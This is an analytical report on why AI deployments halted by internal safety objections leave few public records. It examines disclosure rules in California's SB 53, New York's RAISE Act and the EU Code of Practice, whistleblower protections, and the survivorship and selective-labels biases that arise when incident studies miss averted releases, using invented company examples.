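# Why averted AI deployments leave little documentary record

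## What an averted AI deployment is and why it leaves few public documents

An averted deployment is a planned release of an AI system that an organisation stops or delays indefinitely before the public or any customer can use it. Companies and public bodies often drop planned systems, for reasons such as cost or poor test results. This report focuses on cases in which someone inside the organisation raised a safety or ethical concern and the release then did not happen. These cases matter to AI governance because they bear on how often, and under what conditions, people inside an organisation can stop a system they think is dangerous.

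Averted AI deployments leave few public documents. A released system generates product pages, user complaints, press coverage and, in some places, legally required safety reports. If anyone documented a system that never reached users, those documents stay on the developer's servers.

### The terms

An internal objection is a safety or ethical concern that an organisation's own staff, reviewers or advisers raise against a release it is planning. A petition from campaigners does not count, though an employee may repeat it internally. Outsiders can sometimes establish that a release stopped, but it is much harder to establish that an objection was the cause. Some releases stop without any objection, and many objections do not stop a release.

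*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), a study of why organisations give up on AI projects, uses two broader terms. Non-development is a decision not to build a proposed system. Abandonment is a decision to stop building or using a system, at any point from data collection to years after launch. A team that drops a half-built system it planned to launch has both abandoned the system and averted a deployment. Rejecting a proposal at the first meeting is non-development, but there may never have been a planned deployment to avert.

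Withdrawing a system after release is also abandonment, but it leaves different evidence. People have used the system, some may have complained, and its disappearance is visible. A staged release, in which a developer gives a system to a small group first and widens access later, also counts as a release, and the early users can describe the system. A developer that stops at the first stage has held back part of its plan, which makes this a borderline case of an averted deployment.

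In a near miss, something goes wrong while a system is operating and could cause harm, but luck or vigilance prevents it. For example, a hospital system recommends a lethal dose and a nurse notices. In an averted deployment, the system never goes into operation. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) show in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that definitions of an AI incident disagree over whether to include near harm, and an averted deployment is further removed from actual harm than a near miss.

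A developer may withhold a model from the public but still let its own staff work with it every day, a practice known as internal deployment. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) describes it as use within the provider's organization in place of public release. "Averted" therefore refers only to the release to outsiders.

### The papers of a cancelled product

In an invented example, a software company with 300 employees plans a phone assistant that tells patients how to adjust their prescription doses.

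The deployment of an AI assistant starts with a design note, in which a product manager sets out the users, the market, the expected revenue and a launch date, with a paragraph on risks near the end. The note sits on a shared drive that perhaps thirty people can open. Someone could leak it, or the company could advertise the assistant to customers or investors before launch. Outsiders who have heard about the assistant can notice when it fails to appear, but without a leak or advertising, nobody outside the company knows there was anything to cancel.

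Engineers and two contract pharmacists then test the assistant in 2,000 simulated conversations, and in 14 of them it recommends a dangerous dose. The engineers hold the logs and a spreadsheet of scores. The pharmacists may keep a copy, but their contract forbids them to share it. If the company had launched the assistant, some version of these figures might have appeared in a system card, which developers usually publish at release to describe a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests. Without a launch, no one outside the company is expected to read the spreadsheet.

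The results go to a safety review, where the head of product, a safety engineer, a clinical adviser and a company lawyer meet for an hour. The half-page minutes record that the group discussed dosing errors, asked for more safeguards and will meet again in March. Minutes of this kind record outcomes but not who argued what. The legal department files them. A court, or a regulator with the power to demand documents, could order the company to hand them over, but only if someone knows to ask.

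That evening the safety engineer writes in a chat thread that she cannot support the launch in any form, because patients will act on the answers without checking them. The clinical adviser agrees with her in a phone call that leaves no record. The company's messaging system deletes messages after a year, but before then an employee could copy the thread and pass it on, or a lawsuit could require the company to preserve it.

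Large developers have more formal routes for raising concerns. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), for example, managers are expected to take concerns seriously and escalate them promptly through set reporting pathways. Such a report would probably create a dated file, but an engineer whose manager already agrees with her has little reason to make a formal report.

Three weeks later the chief executive cancels the launch. By then she has also learned that liability insurance will cost double the estimate and that a competitor is ahead. She tells the head of product in person. The surviving records are a product plan with one line missing and a message to the team about a pause to focus on the core business. A journalist who got either document from an employee would find no mention of the engineer or the 14 dangerous answers.

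A researcher who later obtained every surviving record would have the test scores, the minutes and, if she obtained them within the year, the chat thread. She would still have no document connecting the objection to the decision, because the chief executive never wrote one. A judge can order a company to release its files, but that would not supply the missing document, so secrecy and missing records need separate remedies.

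### Why so little becomes public

The most obvious cause, as in the example, is that developers publish safety information when they release something. A system card describes a product for buyers, regulators and critics, and a developer with nothing to release has no such audience. Recent laws require some of this disclosure, but the requirement also mostly begins at release.

The absence of harm also explains much of the missing record. Outsiders usually learn of AI failures from someone with a reason to speak, such as a patient, a rejected job applicant or a grieving family. Sidhu and colleagues point out that providers cannot detect some incidents, which come to light only when the people affected report them to the company, the police or the press. Public incident databases then draw on the news stories. When an objection succeeds in stopping a release, users have nothing to report,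 and because nobody has been injured, there is no one to bring a lawsuit that might compel disclosure.

Cancelled projects also get fewer resources and often less formal documentation, as Chappidi and Singh note in discussing the limits of their own data. People document a system for those who will maintain, audit or buy it, and a cancelled system has no such readers. The team moves to other work within days. A review of why the project ended would take staff time and would mainly record that the company had come close to releasing something dangerous.

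Any documents that do exist are usually confidential, on three legal grounds. Employment contracts and nondisclosure agreements bind the people who sign them. Trade secret law protects information that has commercial value because rivals lack it, and in the United States this can include knowledge of what failed, since a competitor would save money by learning it. Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, so the company in the example could not use it to withhold the 14 dangerous answers. It might well cover the lawyer's written opinion on those answers, which could be the frankest account of the risk.

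The agreements that bind people have drawn the most attention. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms or lose their vested equity (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). The terms would have indefinitely barred former staff from criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of facts already public. OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce them. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes a second dispute that July, when insiders complained that the company's agreements appeared to make staff seek permission before taking information to the authorities.

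These terms were unusually harsh, so the explanation shouldn't rely on them too heavily. An ordinary confidentiality clause is enough to keep an averted deployment quiet. Plans for unreleased products are among the main things such clauses protect, and few people would suspect a company of wrongdoing for having one.

Even a company that wants to explain itself can choose among several true explanations. Chappidi and Singh sort the reasons for dropping AI projects into six groups, from ethical concerns to resource constraints, and conclude that several probably overlap in any one decision. The chief executive in the example had three reasons (the objection, the insurance and the competitor), and she would not be lying if she mentioned only the cost. A product-choice explanation is a public account that attributes a stopped release to strategy, quality, cost or timing and leaves out any objection.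 Such an explanation is attractive because admitting to a safety problem in a cancelled product invites questions about the products still on sale and gives evidence to anyone who later sues over them. But a developer that wants a reputation for caution may emphasize safety in its announcement even when the main reason was money.

Finally, many projects stop through a series of schedule changes rather than a decision that anyone could announce. A company may move a launch from March to June so that the team can add safeguards, then move it to the autumn, and then leave it out of the plan. Some practitioners who told Chappidi and Singh about abandoned systems expected their organisations to resume work on those systems, given more time or staff, and a company has little reason to announce the end of a project that it may revive. If it later releases a safer version, the public record will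 show a launch, and the months in which an objection delayed it will look like development time.

### What three disclosure regimes require

The claim that publication duties are tied to release can be checked against three legal texts in particular: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. All three concern the most powerful models and the gravest risks. The two state laws apply to "frontier models", trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The dosing assistant would fall outside all three unless its maker had also trained such a model, and so would most of the systems that organisations quietly drop.

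| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted September 2025 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Voluntary means of complying with the AI Act |
| Publication | Safety framework; a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model | As in California | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
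| Filing with an authority | Critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days; regular summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Incidents, generally within 72 hours; similar summaries; a statement of ownership and contacts | Framework, full model report, serious incidents |
| Trigger for the report on a model | Making it available to a third party | As in California | Placing it on the EU market |
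| Internal use | Inside the framework and the confidential summaries | As in California | Named in the Code; the reach of the AI Act itself is unsettled |
| Record of a decision not to release | None | None | "Key decisions" on risk, available to the AI Office on request |

California's SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a frontier model. Under the bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer "deploys" a model when it lets a third party use, copy or modify the model or build it into other software. Giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count. A developer could therefore commission months of outside testing, read the results and cancel the launch without having to publish a report. A large developer's report would have summarised its assessments of catastrophic risk, their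 results and the role of outside evaluators, which is the information most likely to explain a cancellation.

Other duties start earlier. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it reviews risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. The public can therefore read the procedure, but has no right to learn when a developer has followed it and decided not to proceed.

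The state laws reach furthest into companies' nonpublic activity in their rules on internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) rates SB 53 and the RAISE Act as the most explicit attempts to address such use among the frameworks it compares. If a large developer cancels a model's launch but lets its engineers keep using it, the developer must send state officials a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Officials may learn from the summary that the model exists, but the developer doesn't have to disclose that it had planned a launch. Both states exempt these summaries from their public records laws. If the developer shelves the model altogether, there is no internal use to assess, so officials receive no such summary.

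Proposals for fuller disclosure would also leave out models that nobody uses. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), for example, suggests that developers report on the capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance of the models they use internally.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This probably does little to keep explanations of cancelled launches honest, because a developer that cites cost has made no statement about catastrophic risk, and the law does not require it to volunteer one.

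The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law, including its definition of "deploy". The governor first signed the act in December 2025 and signed the amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act differs from California's law in two relevant ways. First, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before developing a frontier model in the state, so the duty applies before release. However, the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact persons, and does not cover its models or decisions. Second, the new state office in charge may consider further reporting or publication requirements that would serve safety and transparency. This wording seems broad enough to allow a rule on cancelled releases, though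 the act's examples cover other things, such as information after a critical safety incident.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* comes closest to requiring a record. Companies that sign the Code promise to go ahead with developing, marketing or using a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. If they have not, they must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, and they must add safeguards and assess it again.

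The Code does not require a report on a decision not to release a model. Signatories owe the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the Code, a Model Report by the time a model goes on the market. In the part headed "Reasons for proceeding", the company must justify its judgement that the risks are acceptable and describe how it reached its decision, including any outside influence. The report has no equivalent part for reasons not to proceed.

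The Code's "Additional documentation" duty goes further. Signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their assessment and mitigation of systemic risk, so that they can show the AI Office they have followed the Code. A decision to hold back a model because its risks were unacceptable seems to qualify. This is the only provision in the three texts that comes close to requiring a record of an averted deployment, and it is weak in practice. The AI Office sees the record only if it asks, and the signatory need not keep the material in one place and may compile it after the request arrives. Signatories must keep technical documents such as evaluation results for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, but that period never starts if the model is never put on the market.

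Officials might also notice when an expected model never appears. A Model Report on a released model must outline how the company intends to develop it over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ. If a report described a successor that never arrived, the AI Office would have grounds to ask why. The public would not have the same grounds, since it receives at most a summary with sensitive commercial information removed. The reason could be innocent, since the Code treats information about future business plans as subject to change.

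It is unclear whether the AI Act covers models used only internally. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* gives arguments on both sides, while *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds several ways the Act could apply, though their limits are untested. If a developer uses a model only internally, the answer may determine whether any European official has a right to know about it.

### Whistleblower protection and the concern that was heeded

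*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a reference for laboratory staff, groups the Californian and European rules under incident reporting, model evaluation, risk management and whistleblower protection. Whistleblower protection seems the most likely to reveal an internal objection, because it is the only category that starts with an employee's concern.

The whistleblower chapter of California's SB 53 protects a narrow group of "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The chapter does not list newspapers as recipients. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger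 to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the law on frontier models. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The developer may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the disclosure. California's general whistleblower law still protects other staff.

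A concern that was heeded could pass through this system inside the company. An employee's objection to her own manager counts as a protected disclosure if the danger is grave enough. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send the person who used it a monthly update on the investigation and any action taken, and share the disclosures and responses with officers and directors every quarter. If a company stopped a launch because of such a report, the updates would put the objection and the response together in writing, which the file on the dosing assistant did not do. This would be the best record of an averted deployment that any of these laws is likely to produce. But the updates stay within the company, and an employee who has persuaded her manager in conversation does not need to use the channel.

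A concern that a company heeds goes unrecorded outside it. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual anonymised and aggregated report on employee disclosures, but it will include only those the attorney general has reviewed. A worker whose employer has already cancelled the launch has no reason to write to the attorney general. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) describes the purpose of whistleblower programmes as helping to uncover noncompliance, and a company that cancels a launch on its safety engineer's advice has ordinarily complied.

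Whistleblowers have less protection elsewhere. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, although earlier drafts did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act builds on a general directive that protects whistleblowers. The Act also gives people a right to complain to a market surveillance authority about infringements. The Code adds non-retaliation and working internal channels, but only as example signs of a healthy risk culture. Its chairs thought the legal protection was limited and recommended that the AI Office set up a dedicated channel for disclosures about AI. All of these routes are for reporting a danger or a breach to an authority.

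Companies have begun to publish their internal policies for raising concerns. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which campaigns for such publication, OpenAI was the first frontier developer to do so, in October 2024, and Anthropic has since released a policy on breaches of its safety policy. AIWI listed xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as still to follow. The Information reported that one unnamed company answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Employees can use a published policy to find out where to take a concern, and outsiders can learn from it how the reporting channel works, but not what has been reported.

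Whistleblower protection can even lapse once a deployment has been averted. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls whistleblower law only a partial answer to trade secrecy, and this is one of the gaps. SB 53 overrides a confidentiality agreement when the employee reasonably believes that the developer's activities pose a grave danger or that it has broken the frontier-model law. Once the company has cancelled the launch and shelved the model, there may be no such danger or violation. An engineer who then wanted to tell the attorney general or anyone else what she had prevented would, on a plain reading, have no disclosure that SB 53 protects, and her confidentiality agreement would still bind her.

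## How missing cases distort the lessons drawn from AI failures

Because stopped releases leave so few public documents, people who study how AI goes wrong work almost entirely from systems that companies released. This exposes their conclusions to survivorship bias, the error of treating the cases that passed a filter as if they were all the cases. Here the filter is the decision to release. An objection that stops a launch also removes that launch from the sample, so the objections outsiders can see are mostly ones that failed to prevent a release.

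Someone who reads many incident reports may keep finding the same story, in which an engineer warned of a danger, a manager went ahead and people got hurt. Each account may be true. But the story would still appear regularly if managers heeded half of the warnings they received, because averted deployments leave little record.

### An invented company with 1,000 planned releases

Suppose a company plans to release 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. Its staff object to 80 of the dangerous systems and 90 of the safe ones. Managers heed half of the objections in each group, so 40 dangerous and 45 safe systems are never released. The company releases the other 60 dangerous systems, 40 despite an objection and 20 without one. Half of the systems in each of these two groups cause an incident, so there are 30 incidents, 20 with an overridden objection and 10 with no objection.

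Investigators who study all 30 incidents find an overridden warning in 20 of them. They cannot find an incident with a heeded warning, because heeding a warning stops the release. They do not see the 85 heeded objections, the roughly 20 incidents that those objections prevented, or the 45 safe systems that the company gave up unnecessarily. The company does what its safety staff ask half the time. But a newspaper could accurately report that staff had warned of 20 disasters and that managers overruled them every time, and most readers would conclude that the company ignores its safety staff.

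The general relation takes two quantities. Let *s* be the objection rate, the share of dangerous planned releases against which someone inside objects, and let *h* be the heeding rate, the share of internal objections that stop the release. Of all dangerous plans, a share *s*(1 − *h*) goes ahead over an objection and a share 1 − *s* goes ahead without one. Added together, these come to 1 − *sh*. If systems in both groups are equally likely to cause an incident, the share of incidents that show an overridden warning is

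*s*(1 − *h*) / (1 − *sh*).

This is 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds, when *s* = 0.8 and *h* = 0.5, as in the example. It is also two thirds when *s* = 2/3 and *h* = 0. An organisation that heeds half its warnings can therefore produce the same figure as one that heeds none. A second invented company shows that the resemblance can go further.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Planned releases | 1,000 | 915 |
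| Dangerous plans | 100 | 60 |
| Objections to dangerous plans | 80 | 40 |
| Objections to safe plans | 90 | 45 |
| Objections that stopped a release | 85 | 0 |
| Systems released | 915 | 915 |
| Incidents | 30 | 30 |
| Incidents after an overridden warning | 20 | 20 |

Suppose company A cancels some systems when its staff object, while company B overrides every objection. Both release the same number of systems, with the same number of dangerous ones and the same number of overridden objections. An outsider who knew everything about the released systems, including every internal email about them, could not tell which company listens to its staff.

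The investigators can use the two-thirds figure to work out a minimum objection rate. Solving the formula for *s* gives an objection rate of 0.67 if managers heed no objections, 0.8 if they heed half and about 0.95 if they heed nine in ten. Staff must therefore have objected to at least two thirds of the dangerous plans, but the heeding rate could be anything from zero to just below one.

The figure can also make a worse company look better. Suppose the staff of company A were more timid and objected to only 40 of the 100 dangerous plans, with managers still heeding half of the objections. The company would then release 80 dangerous systems and cause 40 incidents, but only 10 of the incidents, or a quarter, would involve an overridden warning. That share would make the company seem to have become much more attentive to its staff.

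These results depend on assumptions that will not hold at real companies. The formula assumes that dangerous systems are equally likely to cause incidents whether or not staff warned about them, although staff may well object to the worst ones. If half of the dangerous systems with an overridden warning caused incidents but only a quarter of the unwarned ones did, investigators would see 25 incidents and find a warning in 80% of them, even though staff and managers behaved no differently. The formula also assumes that safe systems never cause incidents and that an objection either stops a release or changes nothing, but many objections lead to a delay or an added safeguard. Finally, it assumes that investigators learn of every incident and every warning. Reports get lost at several stages, and if a company deletes its chat messages after a year, an incident that staff predicted can look like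 one that nobody foresaw.

A count of all planned releases would distinguish the two companies, since A planned 85 more systems than it released and B released everything it planned. Real companies also drop products over cost or poor quality, so the count would need to include whether anyone objected to each plan and what became of it. For company A, it would then show 170 objections and 85 stopped releases, and readers could calculate the heeding rate, provided that the objections had caused the stops. The company would also have to decide when an idea becomes a plan. If it started counting at the final safety review, it would miss every objection that ended a project earlier.

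### Missing failures and missing successes

Research on business success has a better-known version of this problem. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, argued that managers learn from a biased sample of other organisations because many that failed are no longer there to observe. Books and the business press add to the bias by focusing on successful companies. As a result, a risky practice that is unrelated to performance across all companies can seem to improve it among the survivors.

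Suppose a hundred cautious firms each earn 5 million a year. A hundred risky firms also average 5 million, but half of them earn 20 million and the other half lose 10 million and close. A visitor who arrives after the closures finds 100 cautious firms earning 5 million and 50 risky firms earning 20 million, and concludes that risky firms earn more. Krakovsky (2004), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that the idea came to Denrell in a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker praised their persistence and their ability to win support from sceptics, and Denrell thought that a person would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly.

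Denrell's managers overrate risk-taking because they see too few failures. Averted AI deployments create the opposite bias, because the missing cases are successes of prevention. People who study AI incidents see too few heeded warnings and will tend to underrate internal objection. An engineer may decide that speaking up is pointless, and a legislator may decide that internal review never works and that only outside control can help. Either conclusion could be right, but a file of incidents is poor evidence for it, because the file would contain no heeded warnings however many there had been.

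Averted AI deployments are also harder to document than failed businesses. A patient researcher can trace a bankrupt firm through its former customers, creditors and published accounts, but an averted deployment may never have been public.

Better records would not fix every problem Denrell describes. According to Krakovsky, Denrell thinks that people who know as much about failures as about successes still call the same behaviour visionary if it turned out well and reckless if it did not. Managers who override a warning can be judged the same way. In company A they did so 85 times, and 65 of those releases caused no incident. Colleagues might remember the managers behind those 65 releases for keeping a nervous team on schedule.

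### Nobody learns whether a heeded objection was right

Even a complete list of stopped releases would not show whether each system would have done harm. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which the decisions being studied also determine which outcomes can be observed. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a small-loans company that wanted to know whether software could make better lending decisions than its loan officers. The company had repayment records only for the loans that the officers had approved. D'Amour could therefore check whether borrowers the software would have refused had defaulted, but had no repayment records for people the software would have approved and the officers had turned down.

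Missing cases also distort the evidence wherever a decision screens people in or out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a judge who detains a defendant before trial never finds out what the defendant would have done if released. It also cites research in which testing lending software only on approved applicants misrepresented its accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

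As in the loan example, a company can check a stricter release rule against its past outcomes, but not a looser one. Suppose someone proposes that company A should heed every staff objection. The company released all 85 of the systems on which it overrode its staff, so it can check what would have changed. It would have avoided 20 incidents and given up 65 systems that caused none, and it can debate whether that trade is worthwhile. If someone proposes instead that the company has become too timid and should heed fewer objections, the answer depends on how another 85 systems would have turned out, and those never ran.

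The outcomes of overridden objections are an unreliable guide to what the heeded ones prevented, because managers do not pick at random which objections to heed. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the problem gets worse when the person deciding, such as a judge, has information that the records lack. A chief executive who has talked to the engineer in person has such information. If she stops the launches that sound most alarming, the heeded objections probably prevented more incidents than the overridden ones would suggest. If she heeds objections mainly to products with little revenue at stake, they may have prevented fewer, and the file might not show which she did.

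People inside the company lack this feedback too. When an engineer's objection stops a product, she never sees proof that she was right, and the manager who listened to her sees only the cancelled product and its cost.

Experiments on business decisions suggest how missing cases affect learning. The draft manuscript *Learning from Omission Errors* distinguishes errors of commission, such as launching a product that loses money, from errors of omission, such as rejecting a product that would have made money. In the main experiment, 123 online workers in the United States each played a manager who accepted or rejected 20 proposed cars, one after another. Each car combined an engine, a transmission and a body style, and each feature added or subtracted a fixed number of points, so a careful player could work out which features were good. Players earned a bonus of up to about a dollar, depending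 on their score.

The researchers randomly gave players one of three kinds of feedback. Some learned only how the cars they had launched performed. Others also learned how each rejected car would have performed. The rest were not told this directly but could see a competitor's cars and results. The researchers tested whether a player's errors in the previous four rounds predicted a correct decision in the next one, which they took as a sign of learning.

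Players who saw results only for the cars they launched learned from bad launches, with each recent one raising the odds of a correct decision by 43%. They showed no sign of learning from wrong rejections, which they had no way of knowing about. When players could also see how rejected cars would have done, each recent wrong rejection raised the odds by 39%, but the effect of bad launches was no longer statistically detectable. The manuscript suggests that learning from one kind of error may crowd out learning from the other. This pattern did not appear in a simpler version with two features per car, where players learned from bad launches under all three kinds of feedback and the researchers found no support for learning from wrong rejections.

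Watching a competitor helped some players more than others. Those who were ahead learned from their wrong rejections, while those who were behind learned mainly from their own bad launches. In a follow-up, players saw stars beside the competitor's cars and were later asked to recall the smallest number they had seen. Those who had spent more rounds in the lead remembered it better, which suggests they had paid more attention to the competitor.

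For AI developers, the closest parallel to a wrongly rejected car is a safe system stopped by a mistaken objection. Without outside information, a company should get better at avoiding bad launches but not at recognising mistaken objections. A rival's release of a similar system can supply some of that information, and any harm it causes would suggest that the objection was right. The competitor results hint that a company trailing its rivals might pay less attention to such evidence, but they are weak because they come from 416 decisions in the main version and several of the effects are significant only at the lenient threshold of p < 0.1. The experiments also did not involve safety, and players risked cents and got instant, exact feedback, whereas real managers risk their jobs and may wait years for results. The least surprising finding, that people do not learn from outcomes they never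 see, is also the one that transfers most easily to AI developers.

### Choosing fair cases for comparison

Political scientists have argued for decades about a related mistake, selection on the dependent variable, which means studying only cases in which the outcome to be explained occurred. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes 1990) shows how this mistake distorted research on economic growth. Scholars had studied fast-growing countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, noticed that their governments tightly controlled labour, and inferred that repressing labour helps an economy grow.

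Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth per head between 1960 and 1982. Among East Asian countries, differences in repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth. In a much wider sample that included slow-growing countries, the figure fell to 7% and the slope turned slightly negative. Governments repressed labour just as often where growth was slow. Geddes did not claim to have refuted the theory that repression helps growth, since other factors might be hiding a real effect. In the article's published version, Geddes retested three well-known studies on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, and each time reached a different conclusion from the original study.

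Growth in East Asia was unusually high, so picking countries from that region had nearly the same effect as picking them for their growth. Choosing AI cases from press coverage, or from the companies with the most famous scandals, could likewise select for incidents, even if incidents aren't part of the selection rule.

Official inquiries make this mistake almost by design, because they are set up in response to failures. In *Thinking Clearly with Data*, Bueno de Mesquita and Fowler (2021) invent a school band director who looks back at 88 poor performances and finds that 80 followed a week of hard rehearsal. Hard rehearsal seems to be the cause until the director also counts the good performances. The band did well after 300 of 380 weeks of hard rehearsal (79%), but after only 12 of 20 easy weeks (60%). Most poor performances followed hard rehearsal because the band nearly always rehearsed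 hard.

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had correctly warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. Bueno de Mesquita and Fowler argue that to judge whether going ahead was a bad decision at the time, investigators would also have to check whether engineers had raised scientifically valid concerns before many launches that succeeded. If they nearly always had, such a concern would be little help in predicting which launch would fail.

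An AI company could answer the equivalent question without knowing anything about the releases it stopped, but it would need to compare all the systems it released, including those that caused no incident. In company A, 20 of the 85 systems released over an objection caused an incident (24%), against 10 of the 830 released without one (about 1%). The staff's warnings are therefore highly informative, even though most of the warnings that managers overrode were not followed by an incident. Investigators who read only the 30 incident files could not discover either fact.

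It is harder to decide which uneventful cases belong in the comparison. A company may release hundreds of spelling tools and photo filters that nobody thinks could cause serious harm, and including them would make any safety process look excellent. Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, advise researchers to include a negative case, one in which the outcome did not happen, only if the outcome was possible. A study of why some medical chatbots injure patients should compare them with other chatbots that give medical advice and leave out photo filters.

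"Possible" is a matter of degree, however, so researchers have to choose a cutoff. *Appendix F*, the methods appendix to a study of government intervention, objects that any cutoff on a continuous scale is subjective and that a high one may exclude instructive cases. The appendix tests two cutoffs, the median and the average of each causal factor, and finds that either would exclude only a handful of cases. The study then drew four negative cases at random from those in which intervention had been most likely. *Negative Case Selection* (Mikkelsen 2017) also argues for studying negative cases more widely than the usual advice allows.

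A fair study of AI releases could start with a group of cases chosen without regard to how they ended, such as every plan in one year for a system that gives medical, legal or financial advice. Researchers would then sample at random from the plans that the company stopped, the releases that went well and the releases that caused harm. Defining "dangerous" as "someone objected" would be a mistake, because every dangerous plan would then have an objection by definition. Researchers would also need the company's full list of plans, which outsiders almost never have.

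### Bounds that hold whatever the unseen cases were

If a company did share its list, researchers could calculate a range that must contain the true answer, without guessing how the stopped systems would have behaved. They would find one end of the range by assuming that every stopped system would have caused an incident, and the other by assuming that none would.

Suppose company A wants to know how often its staff's objections are correct, meaning that the system caused an incident or would have. Staff made 170 objections. Managers overrode 85 of them, and 20 of those systems caused incidents. Managers stopped the other 85 systems. If none of the stopped systems would have caused an incident, the objections were correct in 20 of 170 cases, or 12%. If all of them would have, the figure is 105 of 170, or 62%. The true figure in this invented example is about 24%, but the company cannot narrow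 the range from its records alone.

The range is 50 percentage points wide because the company heeded 50% of the objections. If a company heeded every objection, its range would run from 0 to 100%. Company B heeded none, so it would know its figure exactly. A company that heeds more of its staff's objections can therefore learn less from its own records about whether the staff are right.

Researchers can narrow the range by adding an explicit assumption. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) limits how far the odds of an outcome may differ between hidden cases and otherwise similar observed ones. In company A, the odds of an incident after an overridden objection were 20 to 65. If the odds for the stopped systems were between half and double that, the heeded objections prevented between 11 and 32 incidents, and between 18% and 31% of all objections were borne out. The data cannot settle whether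 "half to double" is reasonable, because that is a judgement about how managers choose which objections to heed.

Without some such limit, even a simple ranking can be impossible. Mansouri gives an example with two forecasting rules, one that always predicts "no" and one that always predicts "yes". Only a quarter of the outcomes are on record, and these split evenly, so the two rules look equally bad. If every hidden outcome is "no", the first rule has an average loss of 0.25 over its worst half of cases, and the second has a loss of 1. If every hidden outcome is "yes", the scores swap. Collecting more records of the same kind would never show which rule is better.

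Uncovering a few well-chosen hidden outcomes can greatly reduce ambiguity. Mansouri tested this on loans whose repayment was known but deliberately masked. Revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes, starting with those that mattered most to the result, removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity, while revealing the same number at random removed 16%. A developer could similarly choose a few of its stopped systems to test thoroughly in simulation. The results would be less reliable than a repayment record, because a simulation can't show whether a real patient would have taken the wrong dose.

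Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, suggest that bounds under selection, a method they credit to Manski, could help researchers estimate risk from incident databases. But to bound the rate at which warnings are heeded, researchers would need to know how many cases are missing, and incident databases don't record releases that never happened.

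### What incidents can still teach

Many investigators would reply that they want to know how a dangerous system got from a test result, past a review and out to the public, rather than how often warnings work. One well-documented failure may be enough for that purpose. The standard advice to students is not to study only cases that share the same outcome, but the sociologist Charles Ragin wrote *Analytic Induction for Social Research* (2023) to give them some tools for doing so. Organisations facing rare disasters have little choice but to learn from a few cases. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz study how organisations learn from very rare events, and warn that the methods they observed do not guarantee agreement on what the events mean.

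Investigators can establish what went wrong in a single failure without studying the cases where failure was averted. Bueno de Mesquita and Fowler, who are harsh critics of inquiries, still call a close look at a failure a sensible place to start. The *Challenger* inquiry did not need a sample of successful launches to establish that cold had made the seals fail. An AI investigator can likewise show from one set of emails that a safety engineer reported dangerous answers in March, that the report never reached the person who approved the launch, and that the same dangerous answers later hurt someone. Those findings would still be true if warnings had been heeded elsewhere.

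Missing cases also make it harder for an investigator to say which factor caused a failure. Suppose the file shows a tight deadline, an understaffed review team and an overridden objection. To pick one as the cause, the investigator needs some belief about how launches go without it, and that belief probably comes from other incident reports. This may be one reason why *Insights and Pitfalls* (Collier and Mahoney, 1996) argues that selection bias should worry qualitative researchers even if they do not care whether their findings generalise. The article also warns critics that disputes over selection bias are often about what a study is trying to explain and what it should compare, so the charge alone does not refute a case study.

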